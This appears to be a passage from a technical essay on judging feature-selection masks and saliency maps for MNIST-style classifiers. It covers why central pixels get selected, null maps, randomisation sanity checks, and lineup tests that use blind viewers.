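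Wojtas and Chen compare the resulting map with three others. One comes from Deep Feature Selection (DFS), which learns a weight for each pixel under a penalty, another from averaging a trained network's gradients over many images, and the third from a random forest. They call their own map meaningful and say it vividly highlights the pixels that distinguish the two digits. The random forest's map is similar. They say the maps from DFS and averaged gradients are not explainable.

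They report these test accuracies:

| Method | Pixels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and selector | 85 | 99.31% |
| Averaged gradients | 784 | 99.27% |
| Random forest | 784 | 98.84% |
| DFS | 212 | 97.42% |

The 99.27% in the second row is the accuracy of a network trained on all 784 pixels, not a score for the averaged-gradient ranking. The gradients were averaged after training, so reversing or shuffling the ranking would leave that accuracy unchanged. The random forest's 98.84% has the same limitation. The two figures therefore don't show that the new ranking is at least as good while using a ninth of the pixels. A comparison of the rankings would require training the same kind of classifier on the top 85 pixels from each and comparing the results.

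The gap between the first two rows amounts to less than one extra error per run on 1,984 images. It may not come from the choice of pixels, because the operator differs from the other networks in two ways. It receives both the masked image and the mask, 1,568 inputs in all, so that it can distinguish a removed pixel from a dark one. It also trains on many different subsets, which the paper suggests could improve performance on new images when training data are limited.

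A network that saw only the 85 pixels made about 14 errors in 1,984 images, so those pixels contain nearly everything such a network needs to separate a 3 from an 8. The DFS figure is also evidence about its selection, because the network used only 212 pixels, but the penalty may have impaired the network as well as removing pixels.

The presentation favours the new method slightly. Of the maps in the figure, only the new method's is laid over the average 3 and the average 8, which lets a reader see which strokes the pixels fall on. An appendix adds the new method's maps from the other four folds and describes them as very consistent. This is useful evidence of stability, but in ordinary five-fold cross-validation any two training sets share three-quarters of their images, and a method that favoured the same pixel positions whatever the data would also be consistent. The paper's tests on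 synthetic data, where the relevant features were known, are better evidence that the method can find relevant features.

### Failures that a picture can expose

Inspection is still worth the few minutes it takes, because pictures make obvious some faults that are easy to miss in a table of accuracies.

Inspection can reveal a ranking that training has hardly changed. The heat maps of QuickSelection and NeuroFS both start with no pattern. A random ranking places about 24 of its top 50 pixels outside the central 20×20 square, and on MNIST a reader would notice them immediately. Indexing errors can look similar, because scrambling the pixel order scatters a compact selection into the margin. Simple errors such as a transpose are harder to see and require the test pixel described earlier.

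A related fault is selecting pixels that never change. A border pixel that is black in every training image cannot help distinguish classes, so selecting it wastes a place in the subset. Inspecting a picture can reveal this fault, but counting the selected pixels whose brightness never varies measures it without relying on judgement, and takes one line of code. Counting also avoids wrongly dismissing pixels near the edge in Fashion-MNIST, where they often vary and may be worth selecting.

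A mask can collapse by giving all pixels nearly equal scores, as in the design that Liao and colleagues rejected, or by putting nearly all the weight on one pixel. The first fault is visible only if the plot shows the raw scores, while any colour scale that represents the scores accurately reveals the second. In the Concrete Autoencoder, each of the k selecting units chooses a pixel without regard to the others, so, as Atashgahi and colleagues note, the same pixel may be chosen more than once. The top-50 picture then contains fewer than 50 coloured squares. A reader who checks only whether the pattern looks sensible will probably miss this, though counting the squares would reveal it.

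Looking at the selected features can also expose a flaw in the data that raises accuracy. Wojtas and Chen describe a table of glass samples in which earlier researchers had left each sample's identification number as a feature. Because the file listed the samples by class, the number almost determined the class, and it became one of the most important features. Wojtas and Chen's method exceeded 90% accuracy with the number and fell to between 75% and 80% without it. Anyone who read the names of the top features would have become suspicious. In an image dataset, the equivalent might be a small mark in one corner of the images from a single class. A high importance score in that otherwise empty corner would lead someone to look there.

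Published pictures can leave out failed selections. In the QuickSelection experiments, the Laplacian score, a ranking that needs no neural network, reached only 20.7% accuracy on MNIST with 50 pixels, where guessing would give about 10%. The paper does not show the selected pixels, although they would have made a good test of whether bad selections look bad. A fully connected version of QuickSelection averaged 68.8%, with a standard deviation of 28.7 points over five runs. Some of those runs must have been far better than others, and a picture from a good run would not have shown that others did much worse.

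### Why passing the inspection is weak evidence

The value of a passed inspection depends on how often poor selections also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of good selections and 80% of poor ones look sensible. Someone who starts with even odds that a selection is good should raise the probability to only 54% after seeing a sensible picture, and lower it to 20% after seeing one that does not look sensible. Nobody has measured these rates for MNIST masks, but label-free methods easily produce central, digit-like selections, which suggests that the rate for poor ones is high.

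The picture is not enough to show that a selection is near-optimal. There are about 10⁶⁴ ways to choose 50 pixels from the central 20×20 square alone, and many of them would look sensible. Even among the six published methods that Yasuda and colleagues compared, the best made 500 fewer errors than the worst on 10,000 images.

Pixels on the digits are more likely to carry label information, since the margin contains so little. But almost any reasonable scatter of pixels over the digits will carry some, and a classifier can directly measure how much.

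Most of these pictures do not show what a model relies on, because they do not concern the model that someone would want to explain. Two of the maps in the comparison by Wojtas and Chen do describe models that received the whole image, one for a random forest and one for a network, made with averaged gradients. Wojtas and Chen judged both by appearance, accepting the random forest's map and dismissing the network's. Yet the network classified 99.27% of the digits correctly, and it may have done so by combining weak evidence from pixels all over the frame, in which case a tidy map would have misrepresented it.

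## Why central pixels get selected

On MNIST, the pattern that authors most often accept as sensible is a cluster of selected pixels around the middle of the frame. The strokes that distinguish digits may lie there, but several processes that don't involve the labels can also produce this pattern. Border pixels hardly vary, so any rule that favours variation will avoid them. Training can shrink the weights of pixels that never carry ink. Convolutional networks use central pixels in more calculations than border pixels. In photographs, people also tend to put the subject in the middle. The effects of changing the images, the labels or the network depend on which process is responsible.

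### How unlikely the pattern is by chance

Random choice is the easiest explanation to reject. The central 20×20 box holds 400 of the 784 pixels, so about 25.5 of 50 randomly chosen pixels would fall in the box on average. The chance that all 50 would fall there is "400 choose 50" divided by "784 choose 50", or about 5×10⁻¹⁶.

Few published masks are that tidy. Liao and colleagues write that the central pixels were "mostly" selected, but give no count. If 50 pixels are picked at random, at least 40 fall in the box about once in 80,000 tries, at least 35 about once in 250, and at least 30 about once in eight. A caption with the count is therefore much more informative than one with the word "mostly".

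These probabilities also assume that the method draws each pixel separately. A faulty method might instead always select a 7×7 block, placed at random. The block fits into the frame in 484 positions, 196 of which are entirely inside the box, so the method would select only central pixels about 40% of the time. Five independent runs would all do so only about 1% of the time, so repeated training helps here too.

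### Variation and label information

Some border pixels are black in every image. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports 65 such pixels across all 70,000 MNIST images. The training set contains 60,000 of these images, so it has at least 65 constant pixels. The count rises with fewer images because there are fewer chances for a stray stroke to reach the margin. Needham (2013), in *Kaggle Digit Recognizer*, found 76 constant pixels in 42,000 MNIST digits and 109 in a sample of 1,000. The training set therefore probably has between 65 and 76.

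Needham printed the positions of the 109 pixels, and all of them lie outside the central box, though not symmetrically. All 28 pixels in the top row are blank, compared with 10 in the bottom row. The left column has 25 blank pixels and the right column has 15. The top and bottom rows probably differ because MNIST's makers centred each digit by its centre of gravity, which pushes a top-heavy digit such as a 7 down the frame.

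Skipping constant pixels would not by itself produce a central cluster. If 50 pixels were chosen at random from the 719 that vary, about 28 would fall in the box on average, and the chance that all 50 would is about 4×10⁻¹⁴.

Ranking pixels by variance could favor central ones. If we treat ink as present or absent, a pixel with ink in a share p of the images has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.25 if half the images have ink there and about 0.01 if one in 100 does. On MNIST, the 290 or so most variable pixels account for about 90% of the total variance. Computing this ranking requires no labels or network.

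This explanation is hard to separate from the one about labels, because a pixel that hardly varies cannot carry much information about anything, including the label. Margin pixels are therefore a poor choice under both explanations. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits of information. A yes-or-no pixel with ink in half the images can carry up to one bit about the label, but one with ink in 1% of the images can carry at most 0.08 bits.

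Accuracies show how far a crude rule can go. Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023), in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, ranked pixels by their average brightness over the training images. They compared this with random selection, with a ranking by the total size of each pixel's weights in a trained network, and with their own method. Their method takes a trained network, searches for the few bright pixels that raise its output for each class most, and pools the results. These are the accuracies of networks with two hidden layers of 40 units:

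| Selection | MNIST, 50 pixels | MNIST, 100 pixels | Fashion-MNIST, 50 pixels | Fashion-MNIST, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 89.2% | 93.4% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Average brightness | 85.1% | 92.4% | 51.6% | 62.3% |
| Trained weights | 83.3% | 91.2% | 74.6% | 81.7% |
| Random | 76.0% | 90.6% | 78.8% | 82.8% |

On MNIST, average brightness beat the trained weights at both sizes, and again with a smaller network. On Fashion-MNIST it did far worse than random choice, so results from MNIST alone could have misled a researcher into thinking that the rule finds informative pixels. The brightest pixels in Fashion-MNIST are probably in the middle of the garments, where many classes look alike and neighbouring pixels duplicate each other. A pixel that is always bright has a high average but no variance, so ranking by variance might have done better. The first row slightly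 overstates performance because it reports the best of several settings for each case.

Zhao and colleagues also restricted where their method could select pixels, which gives more direct evidence about location. One version had to select pixels evenly from the four quarters of the frame. Another had to select them evenly from nine cells, which forced it to take more pixels from the upper-right and lower-left corners. With 100 pixels, going from four cells to nine lowered MNIST accuracy by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points in all four comparisons. On Fashion-MNIST, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.8. The corners therefore seem less useful on MNIST, as one would expect if the informative strokes lie elsewhere.

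But a more concentrated selection gave lower accuracy. With no spreading rule, the larger network reached about 83% accuracy on the method's 50 MNIST pixels. Spreading the pixels over the four quarters of the image raised this to between 87.6% and 89.2%.

Useful MNIST pixels can be found without labels. Sokar and colleagues compared label-free methods with two neural methods that use labels, LassoNet and STG. With 50 pixels and a support vector machine, LassoNet reached 94.4% accuracy and STG 92.5%, both below the label-free Concrete Autoencoder and WAST. The pixels needed to reconstruct a digit evidently overlap a good deal with those needed to classify it, so high accuracy from a central selection is little evidence that labels guided the selection.

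Central pixels can still be informative. In *Estimating Global Input Relevance and Enforcing Sparse Representations* (2024), a network learned to separate 0s from 1s while also learning a score for each pixel. The high-scoring pixels included a central cluster, where 1s have ink, and pixels around it, where 0s have ink. Because a 0 is empty where a 1 has its stroke, a single central pixel can be almost enough to tell them apart. Accuracy also rose faster when pixels were added in order of score than with random sets of the same size. But random sets include many blank margin pixels, so random pixels from the central box, or a variance ranking of the same 0s and 1s, would have been a harder comparison.

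### Weights that shrink because nothing uses them

Many rankings come from the weights between the pixels and the first hidden layer, and these weights can be small at the border for a reason that has little to do with the task. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's brightness multiplied by an error signal from the hidden unit. If a border pixel is zero in every image, the gradient is always zero, so the data never change the weight. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, still pulls it towards zero at every step. Without weight decay, the weight keeps its random initial value.

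Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show both outcomes on MNIST in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They trained one fully connected network in the usual way, with a penalty, and compared it with a Bayesian neural network, which draws many sets of weights at random, favouring those that fit the data and a prior distribution. They plotted the weights leading to one hidden unit as a 28×28 image. The weights of always-black pixels near the border were close to zero in the ordinary network but random noise in the Bayesian sample. The paper proves that if an input is always zero, and its weight is independent of the others under the prior, the data do not change that weight's distribution from the prior.

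The Bayesian networks were competitive on ordinary MNIST test digits, so networks with similar accuracy can differ in whether their weight maps have a clean border. The penalty produces the clean border and would do so even if the labels were random.

This affects how we should read pictures of weights. In *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024), a map of average first-layer weights after pruning has its smallest values in the corners, and the paper concludes that "visual attention" there is non-informative to the network's predictions. For pixels that are always black, this is true of the training data, but we could have learned it by counting the black pixels. The small weights add no information about how the network recognises digits.

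*Lightweight Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks in which at least 79.5% of the weights are exactly zero, so that some pixels have no connection at all. With 32 units in the first hidden layer, the ignored pixels lay in the top five rows, the bottom three, the four leftmost columns and the three rightmost. Needham's list of blank pixels is lopsided in the same way, with more blank space at the top than at the bottom and more on the left than on the right. A built-in preference for the centre would have produced a symmetrical border, so this pattern probably came from the images.

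The same paper reports that about 256 units in the first hidden layer were enough for the network to stop ignoring inputs. Such a network must have connections even to pixels that are black in every image, so a non-zero weight doesn't show that a pixel matters. Nor does a small weight show that the pixel was compared with others during training and found useless.

Softmax masks such as the one used by Liao and colleagues have no penalty of their own, but the pixels compete for a fixed total, which can have a similar effect. Let zᵢ be pixel i's value before the softmax, mᵢ its score afterwards, and gᵢ the derivative of the loss with respect to mᵢ. The gradient for zᵢ is then

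mᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ mⱼgⱼ).

For an always-black pixel, gᵢ is zero, so the gradient with respect to zᵢ is −mᵢ Σⱼ mⱼgⱼ. If brightening the whole masked image would reduce the loss, the sum is negative and the gradient is positive, so gradient descent lowers zᵢ. The black pixel loses its share because the network can use that share on other pixels. This, too, would happen with almost any labels the network can learn to fit.

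Retraining without weight decay would distinguish shrinkage from a plain preference for variation. A ranking by weights should lose its clean border, since the black pixels would keep their starting values, while a ranking by variance would not change.

### Positions that the network treats unequally

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and a filter covers central pixels more often than corner pixels. With a 3×3 filter and no padding, a central pixel falls inside nine filter positions and a corner pixel inside one. After two such layers, 81 paths lead from a central pixel to the second layer's output, while a corner pixel still has one. Zero padding, which adds a ring of zeros around each layer's input, reduces the difference by giving a corner pixel 25 paths, still less than a third of a central pixel's 81.

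More paths give central pixels an initial advantage, particularly in maps based on gradients, so an average gradient map from a convolutional network might be brighter in the middle even if the images contained equally useful information everywhere. The extra paths do not guarantee more influence, because training can make the corner's few weights large.

This cannot explain the masks of Liao and colleagues or the results of Zhao and colleagues, because both used fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours or which are central. To check this, someone could scramble the 784 pixels of every image in the same fixed order, train the network, and put the resulting scores back in their original places. The map of scores should be unchanged, apart from differences between random starts. With a convolutional network, the head start would still go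 to the middle of the scrambled frame, so any change in the unscrambled map would show the architecture's influence. However, scrambling also destroys the local shapes that a convolutional network relies on, so its accuracy may fall, which complicates the comparison.

### Readings that fit every pattern

Authors have judged a wide range of patterns sensible after seeing them. Liao and colleagues thought that both their central mask and their more uniform one suited the objects in the images. Takahashi, Takeuchi and Kashima (2025), in *Dynamic Feature Selection from Variable Feature Sets Using Features of Features*, found that their method also preferred central pixels on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it selected surrounding pixels more often than central ones. They took the difference as a sign that the selector could adapt to specific tasks.

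Each explanation is reasonable, and the edge of a garment may well distinguish a coat from a dress better than its middle does. But it is hard to think of a Fashion-MNIST mask that would have counted as a failure. One could explain a central mask by saying that the method finds the garment, a uniform mask by saying that the garment fills the frame, and a border-heavy mask by saying that the outline matters. If all three count as successes, seeing one of them is hardly evidence for the method.

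The two Fashion-MNIST results do not necessarily conflict, because Liao and colleagues learned one ranking for the whole dataset, while Takahashi and colleagues trained a selector that picks pixels separately for each image. The selector picks one pixel at a time, using the brightness of those it has already picked. It also receives every pixel's coordinates, so it can learn directly to favor certain positions. In each image it could choose from only 100 randomly sampled pixels, about 51 of which would fall in the central box.

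That design also makes the map depend on how many pixels the selector may take. With a budget of 50, it could take almost all its pixels from the box. With a budget of 100, it would have to take every available pixel, and the map would be uniform apart from random variation. Accuracy is better evidence that the selector had learned something, since it was higher than with a random selector when the budget was small.

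On MNIST this interpretation is easier to refute, since a mask made mostly of margin pixels would have been a clear failure, but this rules out only very bad masks. A researcher can make the check stricter by writing down a prediction before plotting anything, such as "at least 45 of the top 50 pixels in the central box on MNIST, and at least 15 outside it on Fashion-MNIST". The thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, but the plotted masks could then fail to meet them.

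### How well the centre alone can do

A centre prior is a fixed map that scores each pixel by its closeness to the middle of the image, without using a model. It is a useful baseline because it shows how much of a result position alone can explain, and it has performed well in several fields.

A 2007 paper by Tatler describes a "central fixation bias" in how people view scenes. If viewers look near the middle whatever the picture contains, a map that is bright in the middle will predict their gaze fairly well. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that gaze-prediction benchmarks have long compared methods with simple controls of this kind as well as random maps.

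Another is weakly supervised localisation, in which a model learns only from labels for whole images, such as "dog", and must then show where the object is. Kuturin and colleagues, citing a 2020 evaluation by Choe and colleagues, write that a centre prior largely explained the results. An obvious reason is that photographers tend to centre their subjects. If the dog is usually in the middle, a method can find it without having learned anything about dogs.

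Kuturin and colleagues also ran their own comparison. They had built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews and wanted to know whether attribution maps could serve as evidence for its classifications. They tested 15 attribution methods and three controls that don't use the detector: a random map, a centre prior and a map of the edges in the photograph.

In 200 photographs with a local AI edit, they checked how well each map located the region the editing tool had been asked to change. They measured this by average precision, which is 1 if every pixel in that region ranks above every pixel outside it. They also blurred regions in the order given by each map and recorded the average fall in the detector's score. The table shows that fall minus the fall for a random map, for the edited photographs and for 60 fully generated images.

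| Map | Locating the edit | Deletion, edited photographs | Deletion, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | +0.155 | +0.059 |
| Centre prior | 0.462 | +0.037 | −0.058 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | +0.176 | +0.113 |
| Random | 0.170 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool decomposition | 0.138 | +0.045 | +0.052 |

The region ensemble, one of the paper's own methods, combines three maps and takes about 12 seconds per image. It located the edits best, but the centre prior, which takes about 0.04 seconds, did about as well. Locating the edits was clearly different from finding what the detector responds to. Occlusion, which hides parts of the image and records how the detector's score changes, was much worse at locating edits but among the best in the deletion tests. Pool decomposition, which traces the score back through the detector's last stage, located edits less well than random noise but still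 passed both deletion tests.

On generated images, blurring the centre lowered the detector's score less than blurring random regions did. This is only weak evidence that the centre prior is worse than random, because the 95% interval runs from −0.120 to −0.002 and barely excludes zero. It is safer to conclude that the centre prior showed no advantage over a random map in either deletion test. Its small gain on edited photographs is compatible with zero. Every deletion in this comparison used blur. With an earlier detector, replacing regions with an average colour instead reversed the result for one family of maps.

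The size of the edits helps explain the centre prior's success at locating them. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble scored 0.336 and the centre prior 0.290. On the eight with the largest edits, the ensemble scored 0.743 and the centre prior 0.925. A very large edit almost has to cover the middle of the frame. MNIST is an extreme case, since every digit is in the middle and takes up much of the frame. Checking whether the selected pixels lie on the digit resembles the locating test, in which a map that doesn't depend on the model can match the best method.

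### Moving the digits

A direct test is to move the digits, train again and see whether the mask moves with them. For example, each 28×28 image could go into the upper-left quarter of a black 56×56 frame. If the images determine the pattern, nearly all of the top 50 pixels should lie in that quarter, where random choice would put 12 or 13. If the mask stays in the middle of the larger frame, the method or the network is biased toward that position, and the original central mask was not evidence that the method had found the digits. If the mask moves part of the way, that suggests both causes contribute.

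An ordinary fully connected network with random starting weights treats all positions alike, so the mask should follow the digits. If the mask stays put, the code probably has an error. The test is more informative for convolutional networks and for selectors that receive coordinates, such as the one Takahashi and colleagues built.

A second version scatters the digits. Placing them at random in a larger frame would create a new central pattern, because the box containing the digit would cover middle pixels more often than corner pixels. A 20×20 digit box fits into a 56×56 frame in 37 positions along each side, so it covers a pixel in the middle in 29% of all placements and a corner pixel in fewer than 0.1%. Letting the digits wrap around, so that whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite edge, removes this bias. In the original 28×28 frame, every pixel then falls inside the digit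 box in 51% of placements.

With wrapped digits, no position is special, although a single run may still select an arbitrary clump of pixels. Over many runs, the average number of top-50 pixels in the central box should be close to 25.5. If it stays well above that, the method favours the centre. The result should be reported with the network's accuracy on complete images, because a network that failed to learn the harder task could also produce a flat map.

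| Source of the central pattern | Digits moved to one quarter | Digits scattered with wrap-around |
|---|---|---|
| Informative strokes | Mask follows | No preferred position |
| Pixel variance | Mask follows | No preferred position |
| Shrinkage of unused weights | Mask follows | No preferred position |
| Convolution and padding | Mask pulled towards the frame's centre | Some preference for the centre |
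| Fixed centre prior | Mask stays in the centre | Mask stays in the centre |

A smaller version of the test needs no new frame. According to MNIST's web page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, some classifiers, including nearest-neighbour ones, make fewer errors when the digits are centred by their bounding box instead of their centre of gravity. Re-centring the digits by bounding box would put all the ink inside the central 20×20 box and make the 384 pixels outside it constant. If the images cause the lopsided border in the lightweight networks, retraining them on the re-centred digits should remove the extra blank space at the top. Any classifier used to judge the selected pixels also needs retraining, since Yadav and Bottou found that even a half-pixel shift between training and test digits hurts accuracy.

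As the table shows, label information, variance and shrinkage all move with the ink, so moving the digits cannot separate them. To separate label information from the other two, we can change the labels and keep the images. Suppose each image contains two unrelated digits side by side, and the label names the left one. Both halves vary equally, so a ranking by variance would put about 25 of its top 50 pixels in each half. A mask that depends on the labels should put nearly all of its top 50 on the left, and should switch to the right when the label names the right digit.

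## Comparing the picture with null maps and blind judges

Moving or relabelling the digits tests particular explanations of a mask. A more general check is to compare the mask with null maps, which are produced without the information a reader claims to see. For example, someone who thinks a mask shows where digits differ could compare it with a mask trained on meaningless labels. If the two look alike, the mask's appearance is not evidence for the claim.

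Here too, readers should make their prediction before they see the picture. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, warn against noticing a pattern and then "confirming" it on the same data with a test designed for that pattern. For example, a reader who notices that a mask's lower-left corner is empty learns little by testing the same mask for that gap, because most masks are sparse somewhere. A useful prediction specifies k, the null maps and the measure. One such prediction is that, at k = 50, masks trained on the real labels will share more pixels with each other than with masks trained on permuted labels.

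### What each null map keeps and removes

For a learned mask, permuting the labels usually gives the most informative null map. The researcher shuffles the labels among the training images, so each class keeps its size but a picture of a 7 may be labelled 2, and then trains the network and mask exactly as before. The network can no longer learn what a 7 looks like, but it can still reduce its training loss by memorising each image's label. Memorising requires pixels that differ between images, so the mask can be just as central as one trained on the real labels.

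| Null map | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask trained on permuted labels | Images, class sizes, network design, training procedure | The link between images and labels |
| Map from a network with random weights | Images, network design | Everything the network learned |
| Variance ranking | How much each pixel varies | Labels, network, relations between pixels |
| Edge filter | Outlines in the images | Labels, network |
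| Shuffled scores | The scores themselves | Their positions |

An edge filter marks sudden changes of brightness in one image, so comparing it with a global mask requires averaging its output over the training images. Both the edge filter and the variance ranking are quick to compute, and either may look as sensible on MNIST as a published mask.

The choice of null determines which claim the comparison can test. In *Map Line-ups* (2014), Wickham, Cook and colleagues show six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, one real and five simulated as if deaths in different places were unrelated. The equivalent null for a mask shuffles its scores over the frame. Almost any mask that avoids the margin, even one that ignores the labels, would look different from its shuffled versions, so this null is too easy to reject.

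### The two randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made two of these nulls standard in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In their model parameter randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the attribution map at each step. A map that hardly changes cannot explain what the network has learned. In their data randomisation test, they trained the same kind of network on permuted labels until it fitted more than 95% of the training images, although its test accuracy was no better than guessing. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images.

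Two methods passed both tests: the plain gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In the weight test, their maps stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers were random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

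The results for Integrated Gradients were harder to classify. This method averages the gradient as the image brightens from black to normal, then multiplies the average by the image. On MNIST the multiplication sets the black background to zero, so the digit remains visible even if the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation even when the network was trained on random labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeats the label test on MNIST and reports similar results. Maps multiplied by the image retained its structure, while those without the multiplication looked almost random.

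### Disputes over running and scoring the tests

Critics have mostly accepted that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but they disagree about whether a particular result shows that it does.

One dispute is about the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that because an MNIST image contains nothing but the digit, the map for a random network and a correct map for a trained one may both highlight it. The two maps can then be similar even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld therefore deleted the bottom half of the digit in about half the images and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. On intact digits, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each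 image, and trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure similarity. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch. They proved that a method can get a near-perfect score on the randomization check by producing random noise, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. This gives noisy methods an advantage over smooth ones. The treatment of signs also affects the result. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost at once when they kept positive and negative scores distinct, but not when they used absolute values. Binder and colleagues cite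 a 2018 note in which Sundararajan and Taly make the same point in defence of the method.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the output backwards, because this leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, no later layer can, whether or not it has been randomised, so a faithful map should leave the patch blank before and after. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of equal size, their theorem puts the chance that the weaker group contributes more after randomisation at about 3%. In a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left the outputs for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map would not have changed completely.

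These objections led to repairs. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed averaging the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. They also proposed a test that avoids comparing pictures. It randomises the whole network and calculates

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê is the map after randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of the histogram of a map's scores, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over their range. A positive result means that the map became more disordered, as one would expect. Across ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, none of the ten methods was consistently best. This repair suits learned masks poorly, because a histogram ignores position. Moving all the high scores from the centre to the margin would leave ξ unchanged.

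Passing is therefore necessary for explaining a model, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes it, but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues recommend using the score only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the condition is too weak to distinguish between most existing methods. In a July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey list adversarial manipulation and disagreement between methods as problems alongside failed sanity checks, so a method that passes may still have the others.

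Some papers still infer too much from passing a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but white noise would also have low similarity. A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because the images or the scoring may have caused the failure rather than the method.

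### Applying the tests to a global mask

For a global mask, the result of the weight test can be unrelated to the quality of the ranking, because training produces the mask along with the weights. If the mask is a free list of scores, randomising the network afterwards leaves the mask unchanged, so it fails automatically. If the ranking comes from the first layer's weights, as in QuickSelection, randomising that layer also randomises the ranking, so the ranking passes automatically.

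In the method of Liao and colleagues, a sub-network computes the scores from the images, so even with random weights it might respond to where the ink is. If the scores are instead a free list, a researcher could freeze a network at random weights and train only the mask. This null keeps the images and the real labels but removes the network's learned features. If the resulting mask looks like the original, the picture is no evidence that those features mattered.

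The label test carries over more easily, although each null map requires a new training run. A global mask also avoids the trouble with Integrated Gradients, because a plot of the mask's scores contains no individual digit. The closest published case is *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which applies both tests to masks learned for one image at a time. The paper reports that the masks became less similar to the originals as more of the classifier's layers were randomized.

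Training on permuted labels can fail in a way that makes the real mask look good. A network restricted to a few pixels may be unable to memorise random labels, so its mask may stay close to its starting values. The null mask would then differ from the real one only because its network had learned nothing. The caption should give the training accuracy of both networks, and the researcher should compare the masks at a similar training loss as well as after the same number of epochs.

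Methods that use no labels always fail the label test. With the same seed, QuickSelection would return the same mask after any permutation of the labels, even though its pixels are good for classifying digits. The test shows whether the labels affected the ranking, not whether the pixels are useful.

Binder and colleagues' point about noise also applies here. A ranking that changes greatly from seed to seed will overlap little with its nulls because it overlaps little with any other ranking. The comparison therefore needs several masks trained on the real labels. Two random sets of 50 pixels share 3.2 pixels on average, or 6.25 if both lie inside the central 20×20 box. If masks trained on the real labels share an average of 30 of their top 50 pixels with each other but only 12 with permuted-label masks, that would be good evidence that the labels shaped the ranking. If both averages are 12,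 the low overlap with the nulls shows only that the ranking is unstable.

### Hiding the real mask in a lineup

Overlap is a single number and may miss a difference that a person would notice. Buja and colleagues devised a method, called the lineup after the police procedure, that uses human judgement while controlling the risk of a false discovery. The viewer sees 20 plots, of which 19 show null data and one, in a random position, shows the real data. The viewer picks the plot that looks most different and does not have to explain the choice. A function described in R Documentation's *The line-up protocol* assembles such a display, with 20 plots by default.

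For a learned mask, the researcher would train 19 masks on 19 different permutations of the labels and plot the top 50 pixels of each in the same style as the real mask. If the real labels made no difference to the mask, each of the 20 pictures would be equally likely to stand out, and the viewer would pick the real one with probability 1/20, or 0.05. This holds only if the researcher made all 20 masks in the same way. If the researcher used the real labels to choose λ or the best of several seeds, but didn't do the same for each permutation, the real mask could stand out for that reason alone. Plots of the raw scores might also reveal the real mask through stronger contrast, even if the pixels were in similar places.

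The viewer must not have seen the real mask before, including in a paper or a draft. Buja and colleagues allow analysts to test themselves once, with a program that hides the real plot's position, but not a second time, because they will probably remember details of the plot.

A dataset has only one variance ranking, so variance rankings cannot supply the 19 null maps. Recomputing the ranking on resampled images would give 19 nearly identical maps, and ordinary training noise would make almost any learned mask stand out among them. It is better to show the variance ranking beside the mask and count the pixels they share.

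With several viewers, the p-value is the probability that at least as many would pick the real plot by chance, as *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines it. (The preprint by Buja and colleagues prints the inequality the wrong way round.) If K viewers choose independently, the probability that at least x of them succeed is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ (K choose j) · 0.05ʲ · 0.95ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed from j = x to K.

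If five viewers each have an independent 0.05 chance of picking the real map by guessing, the probability that at least two pick it is 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.023. The probability that all five pick it is about 3 in 10 million.

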